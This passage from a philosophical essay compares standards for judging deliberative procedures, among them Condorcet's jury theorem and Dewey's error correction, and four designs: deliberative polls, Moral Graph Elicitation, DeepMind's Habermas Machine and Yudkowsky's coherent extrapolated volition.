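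Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, requires a procedure to be fair. It must also be possible to argue, in terms all reasonable citizens could accept, that the procedure does better than random choice and at least as well as any available alternative. A decision can be wrong and still be legitimate. Rousseau thought a citizen who loses a vote should conclude she was mistaken, but Estlund asks only that she obey, so a pig farmer who loses fairly can keep saying that parliament got it wrong.

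### Peter's pure epistemic proceduralism

The philosopher Fabienne Peter agrees with Estlund that deliberation should produce knowledge, but she drops the independent standard. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter (2008) argues that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that is politically fair, so that people can take part as equals, and epistemically fair, so that what they know gets a proper hearing. It doesn't also have to approximate a correct outcome that exists apart from the process.

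Peter answers the coin-toss objection by arguing that deliberation does more than choose from a list. It also changes what people want and which options they consider, which Amartya Sen calls the constructive function of democracy. A coin toss can choose between two sizes of pig pen, but it won't prompt anyone to ask whether Denmark should export piglets. Peter also thinks that a focus on correctness gives a poor account of dissent. If one side of a vote must be right, people who go on disagreeing seem mistaken, when they may have noticed something nobody else had understood.

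Peter spells out epistemic fairness with four conditions borrowed from the philosopher of science Helen Longino. There must be public places for criticism. Both critics and defenders must respond to it. They must have publicly stated standards to argue by, which are themselves open to criticism. And they must have roughly equal intellectual authority, so that nobody is treated as more knowledgeable because of wealth or rank. An evaluator can check all four conditions without knowing the right answer.

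But it is fair to ask why anyone should want these particular conditions. The natural reason to respond to critics is that they are sometimes right, but that reason relies on the independent standard again. Peter could instead say that listening to people is a way of respecting them. Then, if two panels met all four conditions and one recommended twice as much space as the other, she couldn't say that either had done better. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes*, a reply to the political scientist Russell Muirhead, argues that Peter's view can't meet the general challenges to purely procedural theories.

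Peter (2016) argues in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy* that there is an epistemic case for democracy when nobody has authority on the issue independently of the procedure. A veterinarian has such authority on whether a docked tail hurts. Peter's standard looks stronger when the panel decides how much that pain should weigh against a farmer's living, because nobody has independent authority on that question.

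### A tendency to reach right answers

Anyone who requires a procedure to reach right answers needs a reason to think that it can. The best-known reason is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group vote independently between two options, one of which is right, and each member has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one. If *p* is above one half, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.

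With three voters and *p* = 0.55, all three are right with probability 0.55³ = 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.408. The majority is therefore right 57% of the time. For 101 voters, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of the probabilities that exactly 51, 52 and so on up to 101 voters are right.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if *p* = 0.55 | Majority is right if *p* = 0.45 |
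|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 31 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Majority voting magnifies the voters' existing tendency to be right or wrong. People who guess will be right half the time, so they do worse only if something biases them, such as a shared moral blind spot. If everyone in a society has grown up believing that pigs hardly suffer, each member of a panel can judge honestly and separately and still be more likely wrong than right. Recruiting more members from that society then makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

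The group's members can't tell which column of the table they are in. With 101 voters, a typical result is about 56 to 45 for the right answer if *p* = 0.55 and about 56 to 45 for the wrong answer if *p* = 0.45, so they see the same split either way. A bigger majority doesn't help, because one would expect 97% approval whether each member were almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. The members can't rely on their own confidence either, because the blind spot has shaped that too. They would need evidence from outside the vote, and they would have to recognise it as evidence.

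Estlund also argues that someone who loses a vote has no better grounds for thinking that the voters are better than chance than for thinking that their decision is wrong, so the theorem gives her no good reason to change her mind. He also doubts that probability alone can support a moral judgement. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, of which 999 are true. Someone draws the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks she can grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still not accept the judgement as her own. This is debatable, since she may have reason to believe the statement and lack only an understanding of why it is true. But he needs only the weaker claim that reasonable people may decline to defer.

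The independence assumption causes further trouble. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that it is in tension with the assumption that voters are competent. The Danish members, for example, became better informed by listening to the same speakers, which also exposed them to the same mistakes. Suppose that a panel's briefing misleads its members on one question in ten, so that *p* is 0.45 on those questions and 0.55 on the rest. One member is then right 54% of the time, 101 members are right 78% of the time, and 1,001 members about 90%. No larger group can do better than 90%. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified premises.

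A procedure can meet Estlund's more modest requirement, that it beat random choice, even if voters are usually wrong on some questions. Suppose that 1,001 voters face ten questions, and each voter has a 0.55 chance of being right on six of them and a 0.30 chance on the other four. Their average competence is only 0.45, yet the majority will almost certainly be right on six of the ten questions. Whether a procedure meets the requirement therefore depends on how voters' errors are distributed across questions.

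Estlund also considers a procedure he calls Queen for a Day, in which a randomly chosen citizen makes each decision. With the numbers in the table, she is right 55% of the time in the better column and 45% in the other, while a majority of 101 is right 84% and 16% of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the group is in the better column. Voting does better if 0.84*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.55*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*), which is true exactly when *q* is above one half. So the case for majority voting depends on thinking that the group is more likely than not to be free of the blind spot. Estlund accepts that his view would recommend Queen for a Day if it turned out to be more accurate.

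An evaluator could try to avoid all this by choosing competent members, but people will dispute any list of qualifications, just as they dispute who the moral experts are. Estlund therefore looks at the circumstances of a deliberation rather than the wisdom of its members. His examples include letting every adult take part, judging an argument without regard to who offers it, drawing people from varied backgrounds, and ensuring they are secure enough to have time for politics. He doesn't claim to have shown that these are sufficient. In a doctoral thesis critical of Estlund, Williams objects to any standard of legitimacy if reasonable citizens will probably never become confident that their authorities meet it. This objection is serious for a theory of who may rule, but less so for an evaluator, who can report that her confidence is low.

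### The capacity to correct errors

If nobody can tell beforehand whether a group has a blind spot, it makes sense to ask what would happen after the group made a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson takes this approach in *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), where she compares Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment with two theorems, Condorcet's and one about diverse groups of problem-solvers. She prefers Dewey's view because it makes better sense of three features of real democracies: citizens know different things, they talk as well as vote, and they learn from elections and protests how earlier decisions turned out. Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, can apply to voters who are exactly alike, never speak to each other and vote only once.

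On the Deweyan account, a law is an experiment. People live under it, those it harms complain, and the government revises it. Somebody who keeps objecting to a law after the vote is useful, because she may be the first to notice a problem with it.

Anderson's case study is community forestry groups in South Asia, which learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. Excluding women is unfair, and it can also leave a group ignorant of how the forest is being used. If the women of a village gather the firewood, but only men sit on the committee that closes part of the forest, the committee may not find out for a long time that the women have started cutting somewhere else.

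An evaluator can apply this standard without estimating *p*, by finding out who would suffer from a mistake, whether they could complain, how soon somebody would have to respond, and whether that person could change anything. Often that person can change little, as with the widely ignored ban on routine tail docking.

Peter objects that Dewey's approach assumes people agree about which problems they are trying to solve. If a welfare rule halves Danish pig production, a pig farmer will call it a failure and a vegan may call it a success, and watching the results for longer won't settle who is right. Dewey could answer that people also revise their goals after living with the consequences. Sometimes they do, which makes the objection much weaker, but nothing guarantees that they will.

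The standard is also weak when those harmed by an error can't complain, as with pigs and people not yet born. A procedure that responds well to complaints may then improve steadily for everyone who can complain while the worst error goes uncorrected.

### Acceptance by those affected

Habermas's discourse principle and Gabriel's search for principles that everyone could endorse both apply this standard. Estlund includes it in his own view as the "liberal criterion of legitimacy", which he takes from Rawls. Under this criterion, a law is adequately justified only if its defenders can give grounds that it would be unreasonable to reject.

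Actual acceptance is easy to measure by surveying Danish farmers and consumers. But people may accept a result because somebody misled them, or because they have given up hope of anything better. They may also refuse a good result because it costs them money, and if every refusal counted, a slaughterhouse could veto any reform. Estlund gives the example of a man who rejects the laws because he insists on being king. Estlund thinks that even many such refusals wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the laws.

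Only reasonable refusals matter, so a great deal depends on what counts as reasonable, which the standard itself doesn't specify. The pig producers' argument that an export ban would break EU law is clearly a reasonable ground for objecting. The objection "this will bankrupt me" is harder to judge. It seems reasonable from a farmer who gets no compensation and borrowed money to build a barn that was legal at the time, but much less so from one who is already breaking the law.

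Still, accuracy can't simply replace acceptance. Biale and Liveriero (2017), in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, argue that decisions need epistemic quality, but that citizens must also count as thinking political agents, not merely as beneficiaries of good policies. They believe Estlund's account falls short on this. A ministry that got every welfare rule right without consulting a single farmer would still be open to criticism for leaving farmers out.

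An evaluator can apply more than one of these standards to the same procedure. Estlund does this when he asks for accuracy among procedures that are already fair. It would be sensible to judge the Danish panel's factual claims by their accuracy, and its weighing of comfort against livelihoods by whether the members had an equal hearing and whether others could reasonably object. Error correction matters for both, and probably matters most when a decision is reversible and nobody has good reason to think the group is more likely to be right than wrong.

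### A checklist for ethical deliberation

Abdou Simon Senghor and Eric Racine, who study health ethics in Montreal, turn Dewey's approach into a practical list of seven criteria in *How to evaluate the quality of an ethical deliberation?* (2022). They divide a deliberation into three moments. The participants first deepen their understanding of the situation, then imagine what they could do, and then compare the options and reach a judgement. The criteria apply at different moments. Senghor and Racine don't sort them by the standards above, so the last column here is an interpretation.

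| Criterion | What to look for | Moment | Standard it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative diversity | People with different experience of the problem take part, and their differences affect the discussion | All three | Fairness, right answers |
| Experiential literacy | Members understand what a situation means to somebody else | Understanding, imagining | Right answers |
| Organisation of experiences | Members use what they have heard to define the problem | Understanding | Right answers |
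| Reflective capacity to instrumentalise the experiences of others | Members draw on other people's experience to judge what is feasible | Imagining | Right answers |
| Interactional creativity | The group develops proposals together, whatever the status of the person who made them | Imagining | Fairness |
| Openness of agents | Nobody dismisses a proposal before the group has examined it | Judging | Fairness, error correction |
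| Quality of the reformulation of scenarios | What members learn from each other changes the options | Judging | Error correction |

The authors call a deliberation partial if it only partly meets the criteria. In their example, a group discusses how a worker treated for cancer should return to work. The union representative ought to speak from the worker's experience, but instead follows a government representative who has more experience of such meetings. Everyone is present, so nobody could detect the problem from a list of participants. Their example of a bad deliberation is a discussion of Black people's unequal access to housing with no Black representative in the room, because the group may fail to recognise the problem at all.

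The authors drew the criteria from their reading of the literature on deliberation, and they propose studying them further through interviews, observation and the analysis of conversations. They don't assign weights to the criteria. Some of the criteria overlap, so two observers could easily disagree about whether a remark showed experiential literacy or the organisation of experiences. The list is probably more useful for finding where a discussion went wrong than for scoring it.

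The list covers mistakes that members correct while they are talking, but not ones that appear after the decision, because Senghor and Racine evaluate the deliberation and leave the resulting action to a later inquiry. They want evaluators to check that nobody's position unduly influences the others, but members who judge freely can still share a mistake they all learned from the same speakers. The list also has no test of whether people outside the group could accept the result.

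### The circularity objection

The checklist's standard, which follows Dewey, is whether an option contributes to human flourishing. This is hardly controversial in a hospital, but on a panel about pig farming it settles part of the panel's question in advance, because the members may want to discuss whether only human flourishing matters.

Someone who wants to judge how a group forms its values, without first saying which values are right, still needs criteria such as openness or equal standing. But those criteria are values too, and people dispute them. A religious community, for example, may believe that its elders should have more say than its teenagers. If the evaluator brings her own criteria, she imposes an answer to part of the question she promised to leave open, and the community has no obvious reason to accept her verdict. If she takes the criteria from the group's own procedure,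 she is judging the procedure by its own standards, and almost any procedure can pass. A sect that teaches obedience to its leader would pass, because the leader would endorse obedience as a good way to form values. She could use a second procedure to choose the criteria for the first, but then somebody has to judge the second.

One reply is to use only minimal criteria that nearly everyone shares. The religious community and its critics may disagree about teenagers, but both will object if somebody lies to the elders or threatens them. Such criteria are enough to condemn the worst procedures, but they help much less in comparing decent ones, such as a panel that meets for 60 hours with four speakers and one that meets for 30 hours with twelve. They also become controversial when applied. Most people would agree that a group should hear from those affected, but they disagree about whether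 that includes pigs.

Another reply is that an evaluator can start with some criteria, apply them to cases she feels sure about, and revise whichever seems less secure, her criteria or her judgment of the result. Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. If a debate that ended in a massacre meets her criteria, she changes the criteria. If a panel she liked fails them, she may conclude that she liked it because it agreed with her. Similarly, under Longino's third condition, a group can criticise its own standards. The history of thermometers suggests that the method can work. The first makers could check their instruments only against how warm things felt, but people later came to trust thermometers over the feeling.

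The weakness is that someone who starts with a blind spot can adjust everything until it fits together and still have the blind spot. Thermometers could be compared with others built on different principles. The closest equivalent here is for people with very different values to make the adjustments separately and see whether they arrive at similar criteria. Agreement would be some evidence that the criteria aren't just a local prejudice, though weaker evidence if the people all grew up in the same culture.

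Habermas and the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel reply more ambitiously that anyone who seriously argues has already accepted certain rules, for example that others may raise objections and that threats don't count as reasons. Someone who argues that nobody should listen to arguments contradicts his own claim by arguing for it. If they are right, the criteria are neither imposed from outside nor chosen by the group, because the critic who raised the circularity objection relied on them in raising it.

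This works quite well against a critic who wants to argue, but not against a ruler who prefers to give orders, or a council of men who argue scrupulously with each other and never admit a woman. They may be wrong to exclude women, but that is hard to derive from the rules they follow among themselves. Someone can also accept that he must answer every objection without agreeing that everyone should have an equal vote. And the presuppositions of argument have as little content as the shared criteria, so they don't determine how many hours a panel needs either.

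None of these replies fully removes the circularity, but an evaluator can reduce its effect. She can publish her criteria before she sees the results, say who would reject them, and repeat the evaluation with her opponents' criteria. If a vegan and a pig farmer each apply their own criteria and both find that a panel heard too little evidence, it doesn't matter much that each started from values the other disputes. If the panel fails only by the vegan's criteria, the evaluator should present the finding as a disagreement about values, because it gives readers who don't share the vegan's values no reason to trust the panel less.

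## Setting out the procedure to be judged, with four designs

A vegan and a pig farmer who evaluate a panel by different criteria can compare their verdicts only if they judged the same procedure. If one read the organisers' plan and the other watched the meetings, they may have judged different procedures. For example, the plan for the Norwegian panel on farm animals included a session with NOAH, but the members never heard from NOAH. So before reaching a verdict, an evaluator needs a written description of what the organisers intended and what took place.

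Writing the description first also partly protects her from her own opinions. Someone who dislikes a panel's recommendations will look hard for a flaw in how it worked, and may overlook the same flaw in a panel that agreed with her. She is more likely to notice it if she has to answer the same questions about both.

Six questions cover most of what she needs:

1. Who enters?
2. What do they learn?
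3. How do they exchange reasons?
4. How do they revise their views?
5. How does anyone combine those views into a result?
6. What happens to the result?

Even a well-documented panel can leave gaps. The 97% approval in Denmark shows the members' views in April 2026, but an evaluator would also need to know their views in January to judge what effect the 32 hours had.

The four designs below differ at every step. In a deliberative poll, people talk to each other. In Moral Graph Elicitation, they talk to a chatbot, and in the Habermas Machine, they write to a program that drafts a statement for the group. In coherent extrapolated volition, they do nothing, because a computer works out what they would have concluded.

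### The deliberative poll

An ordinary opinion poll asks people about subjects that many of them have hardly considered. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what people would think if they had considered those subjects.

The organisers draw a random, representative sample of the population and survey it on the issue. They invite the people in the sample to meet, in person or online, and send them briefing materials that set out the competing arguments. They publish the same materials so that outsiders can check them for balance. At the event, they assign participants at random to small groups, where trained moderators try to make sure that the main arguments on each side come up. The groups also prepare questions for experts and politicians who disagree with each other. At the end, everyone privately answers the original survey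 questions again.

Fishkin wants the discussions to meet five conditions. People's claims should be reasonably truthful, and there should be room for arguments on both sides. Participants should stay polite and listen, judge arguments on their merits, and hear the views of all substantial parts of the population. An evaluator with recordings of the groups could check most of these conditions.

The private questionnaire distinguishes the design from a citizens' panel like Denmark's. Participants don't have to vote in front of each other, agree on anything or write anything together. The organisers count their answers before and after. This removes some of the pressure to conform, but participants can't add an option that the organisers left out. If the survey asks only about pen sizes, it won't record that half the participants came to oppose the export of piglets.

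Fishkin treats the second set of answers as the conclusions the public would probably reach if everyone had the same opportunity. That inference holds only if the sample resembles the public and the briefing is fair. The first survey helps organisers check the sample, because they can compare the people who came with those who answered the questions but stayed at home.

How a poll's result is used depends on who commissioned it. Electric utilities in Texas used deliberative polls in their planning between 1996 and 1998, and the findings led the state to require more renewable energy. In Zeguo, a township on the Chinese coast, officials carried out the participants' recommendations and later used the process to set the annual budget. The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that a vote open to everyone is more legitimate than a decision by people chosen at random. She and Fishkin agree,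 however, that it helps if the public can see the briefing and other inputs behind the result.

Outsiders can inspect the sample, the briefing and the questionnaire fairly easily, but they will find it harder to learn why people changed their minds, as about 70% of participants do by Fishkin's account. Two questionnaires can show that a participant moved from opposing wind power to supporting it, but not whether an expert's answer, a likeable neighbour or the moderator's tone of voice persuaded her.

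### Moral Graph Elicitation

Developers who want an AI system to act on human values need a record of those values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out a procedure for producing one, called Moral Graph Elicitation. They wanted a record more specific than words like "freedom" and less partisan than political slogans.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper conversation. Intimacy is a value here because it is part of what she cares about in the friendship, while being open matters only because she couldn't eat there otherwise.

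Each participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or one from somebody who wants to know what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a time when she lived by the value behind it, or about somebody she admires, and what she or that person paid attention to. It then writes a values card from her replies, with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when a user's eyes light up with interest. The participant can ask for changes, and the software merges cards that seem to express the same value.

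Participants compare values without talking to each other. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and each participant reads three of them and judges whether the person became wiser. In one story, somebody who relied on discipline gets absorbed in astronomy after a chat with a friend and concludes that curiosity works better. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there, because it clarifies what was important about the other or balances it against further concerns. If a majority judge that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one for that context. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph.

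Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading value in each context with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring card. Suppose three cards each have one arrow, pointing to card A, and A has one arrow, pointing to card D. If we only counted arrows, A would beat D by three to one. With PageRank's usual setting, each card starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its score. A then gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, and D gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02, so D wins. This is sensible if whatever is wiser than A is also wiser than everything A improves on. But if people were wrong about the arrow from A to D, that one mistake gives D most of the support they meant for A.

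For the trial, the researchers recruited 500 Americans to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the others. People whose first answer was strongly ideological felt just as well represented as the rest. The researchers also ran two comparison studies on Pol.is, an online tool where people vote on each other's comments, and their procedure scored higher on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

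These are good figures for a 15-minute chatbot conversation, but a participant can be satisfied because she has misunderstood how her answer will be used. In a transcript the researchers published, a Christian participant gets a card headed "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objects that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in this way would violate her own faith. The chatbot replies that the card is specific to her and won't guide interactions with all users, and she accepts it, "but only with fellow Christians". But the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses. If she later said in the survey that she felt well represented, she may have been judging a different procedure from the one she took part in.

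Satisfaction also doesn't show that the arrows point the right way. The researchers designed the stories to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. An evaluator could test this by having GPT-4 write the astronomy story in reverse, so that a dreamer discovers discipline, and showing it to a fresh group. If most of them also said the dreamer had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

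Some evidence suggests that the graph does more than please people. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the graph can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. But this evidence covers only one value in one scenario, and an opponent of abortion might not accept that these participants were the experts.

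The researchers asked participants about the graph, not about how a model trained on it would behave. All three have since worked with Tan Zhi-Xuan and a large group that includes Iason Gabriel on what happens to values after the procedure identifies them. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), they argue that an AI system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals are bad for everyone else. In their example, a user wants meaningful connection. The recommender system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. By then nothing is left of what she wanted. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time.

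Edelman and colleagues blame the loss partly on how people write values down. A list of preferences can show that someone scrolls for three hours a night, but not whether she is glad she does. A written principle can mean almost anything. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate values from cravings and fads, represent shared norms, and keep the reasons behind a value so that people can apply it to new cases. Values cards are one of their examples.

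They say this imposes no particular vision of a good life, just as a grammar doesn't determine what people say. This seems a little too optimistic, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value and what as a craving. They criticize economists who "launder" preferences on similar grounds, saying that the rules for laundering come from outside the theory. Their own rules are at least meant to be explicit, so an evaluator can dispute them. By their own account, thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

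### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a Google DeepMind system that helps a divided group by writing a text all its members can endorse. Like a mediator, it hears from each party in private and then makes a proposal. They called it the Habermas Machine because Habermas thought that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

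A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the average opinion is 65 words long. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how she would rank the 16, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats this to produce several winners, which the members themselves rate and rank. Each member then writes a criticism of the top-ranked statement, again in private. The machine drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account. The members rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes.

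The choice of voting rule can change which statement wins. Suppose the machine predicts that four members will rank three statements X, Y, Z, and that the fifth will rank them Z, Y, X. The Schulze method picks X, because four of the five prefer it to either rival. A rule that tries to spare the unhappiest member would pick Y, which nobody ranks last. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that work on a predecessor of the machine explored a range of such rules, and that designers could choose one that amplifies minorities. Choosing the rule is a decision about fairness, made before participants write anything.

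The research involved 5,734 British residents, most of whom happened to be available on a crowdsourcing site. Only 200 formed a representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited those 200 for an online assembly that met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 paper on scaling up deliberation with AI, incorrectly describes all 5,734 as a representative sample.

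To compare the machine with people, the researchers gave 75 groups a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning statements. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a fairly small margin over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or at including the minority.

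Members of each group also came to agree more. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. On average this score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five groups. In a separate experiment, members only read each other's opinions and agreement didn't increase, which suggests that mediation caused the rise. It may not have mattered much that the mediator was a machine, because groups converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won.

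The statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29% of members on average, and by the researchers' analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But members' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The online assembly produced broadly the same results. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. There was some evidence that they did on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't move. The machine itself may have leaned one way. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of its statements and the direction groups moved, but the estimate pointed slightly towards a link, and the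 test was probably too imprecise to rule out a modest one. An independent team using a different language model could test this better.

The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement, and they want any real-world use to be part of a larger process. If everyone on a panel about pig farming believed that tail docking was painless, the panel could end up with a clear, fair and popular statement that included that false belief.

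Critics have also questioned the goal, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their objections from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion to be structured towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Together, Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such technical fixes take the politics out of political questions.

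Volpe's objection seems right about the training, which rewards endorsement regardless of the reason. Members may endorse a statement because it answers their arguments, or because it is vague enough to offend nobody. The designers reply that people may also endorse a statement because it reports a disagreement fairly. This is possible, and an evaluator could check by reading the statements in the designers' published data.

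Members who never meet might also miss out on relationships and on each other's arguments. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, and the designers concede that private mediation gives people no chance to build any. A member also doesn't see her neighbours' arguments unless the machine includes them, so although she can complain if it leaves out her own, she can't complain about the omission of one she never knew about.

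The predicted ranking is probably the hardest step to inspect. Members rank the finalists, so anyone can compare those predictions with real votes. But nobody ranks the candidates that the machine discarded, and one of them might have been the members' favourite. The designers' further experiments suggest that this simulated election contributed most to the machine's success, and in their 2026 paper they concede that opaque language models can undermine legitimacy. They propose tools that would continuously check the mediator against principles of fairness.

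Some people may not join a panel that uses AI mediation, because *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that certain groups are much less willing to accept it. Others may lack the time. An AI mediator could in theory serve hundreds of people at once, but each of them still has to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) responds to this limit by delegating deliberation to AI representatives.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

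In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a procedure that would require nothing of the people themselves. He asked what goal to give a superintelligent AI, assuming that somebody had solved the harder problem of making it reliably pursue any chosen goal. He suggested that the AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his decision, but in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. The AI would extrapolate it by predicting what Fred would choose if certain things about him were different.

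Fred would know more, as with the boxes, and think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. He would also be more like the person he wishes he were, so if he wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, his volition doesn't include the murder. And he would have "grown up farther together" with other people, because nobody forms their values alone. In this last change the AI does something like deliberation, since it has to predict how people would influence one another.

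Yudkowsky names three quantities that describe how the prediction can go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would readily agree with the result at a short distance but find his own volition incomprehensible at a long one.

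Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. A majority isn't always enough, since Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. He gives no figures for strength, but if the weak preference had a strength of 0.1 and the strong one 0.9, the totals would be 60 × 0.1 = 6 and 10 × 0.9 = 9. The Habermas Machine avoids such sums by using rankings, partly because its designers doubt that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and partly because people could exaggerate. Exaggeration might not be a problem for an AI that read people's minds directly, but it would still need a common scale to compare their preferences.

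Coherence then determines what the AI may do. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and this matters most when the extrapolation covers a long distance. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't push people to eat it, but should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Where humanity's choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open. If the whole extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

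No participant can observe any of this because, as Yudkowsky puts it, nobody has a little display on the back of the neck that shows their volition. A member of the Danish panel can read the recommendations and say that they misrepresent her. But if Fred says that the AI has misrepresented his volition, he may be right, or he may be like the Fred who insists on box A. If the extrapolation covers a short distance, the AI could explain it to him. If it covers a long distance, he would be expected not to understand it, whether it was excellent or worthless.

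Yudkowsky warns that calling a process an extrapolation of volition doesn't make it one, since someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and still call it extrapolation. He also says that no one should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because humans are bad at extrapolating and like to interfere in other people's lives. He thinks an AI would require different precautions. He may be right, but people would need a way to tell a good extrapolation from a bad one before they gave up the right to protest.

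Klingefjord and colleagues object to treating people as black boxes, and would rather record what people care about in a graph that anyone can audit. But the graph includes whatever mistakes people now make about box A. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to remove such mistakes, although people extrapolated by different routes might end up wanting different things.

According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because it conflated a starting point for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. Nobody could build the procedure today. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as something to attempt only with an extremely advanced AI that its builders are extremely confident they can align to complicated targets. The procedure is still useful as a limiting case, because it aims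 to remove every ordinary defect of a panel, including ignorance, haste and ill will, and leaves the people concerned with no way to check whether it has succeeded.

### The four designs side by side

The bottom row of the table names the step that seems hardest to inspect in each design, which is a matter of judgement.

| Question | Deliberative poll | Moral Graph Elicitation | Habermas Machine | Coherent extrapolated volition |
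|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters? | A random, representative sample | In the trial, 500 Americans representative by age, sex and politics | Groups of about five, mostly from a crowdsourcing site, plus 200 representative Britons | All of humanity, as the AI models it |
| What do they learn? | Balanced briefing and answers from competing experts | Other people's values, through cards and stories | What the group statements tell them about other members' views | In the model, everything relevant that the AI knows |
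| How do they exchange reasons? | In small groups with moderators | Through stories that GPT-4 writes | Through private opinions and criticisms, which the machine combines | The AI predicts how people would influence each other |
| How do they revise their views? | They answer the same survey again in private | They refine their card and judge which values are wiser | They criticise a statement, then rank revised ones and rate their positions again | The AI predicts what better-informed and wiser versions of them would want |
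| How does anyone combine the views? | Organisers count the answers | Majorities create arrows, and PageRank ranks the cards | The Schulze method combines predicted rankings, then real ones | The AI weighs agreement by strength and clarity |
| What happens to the result? | It advises whoever commissioned the poll | Developers could train an AI model on it | So far, mainly research; possibly advice to a larger process | The AI acts on it |
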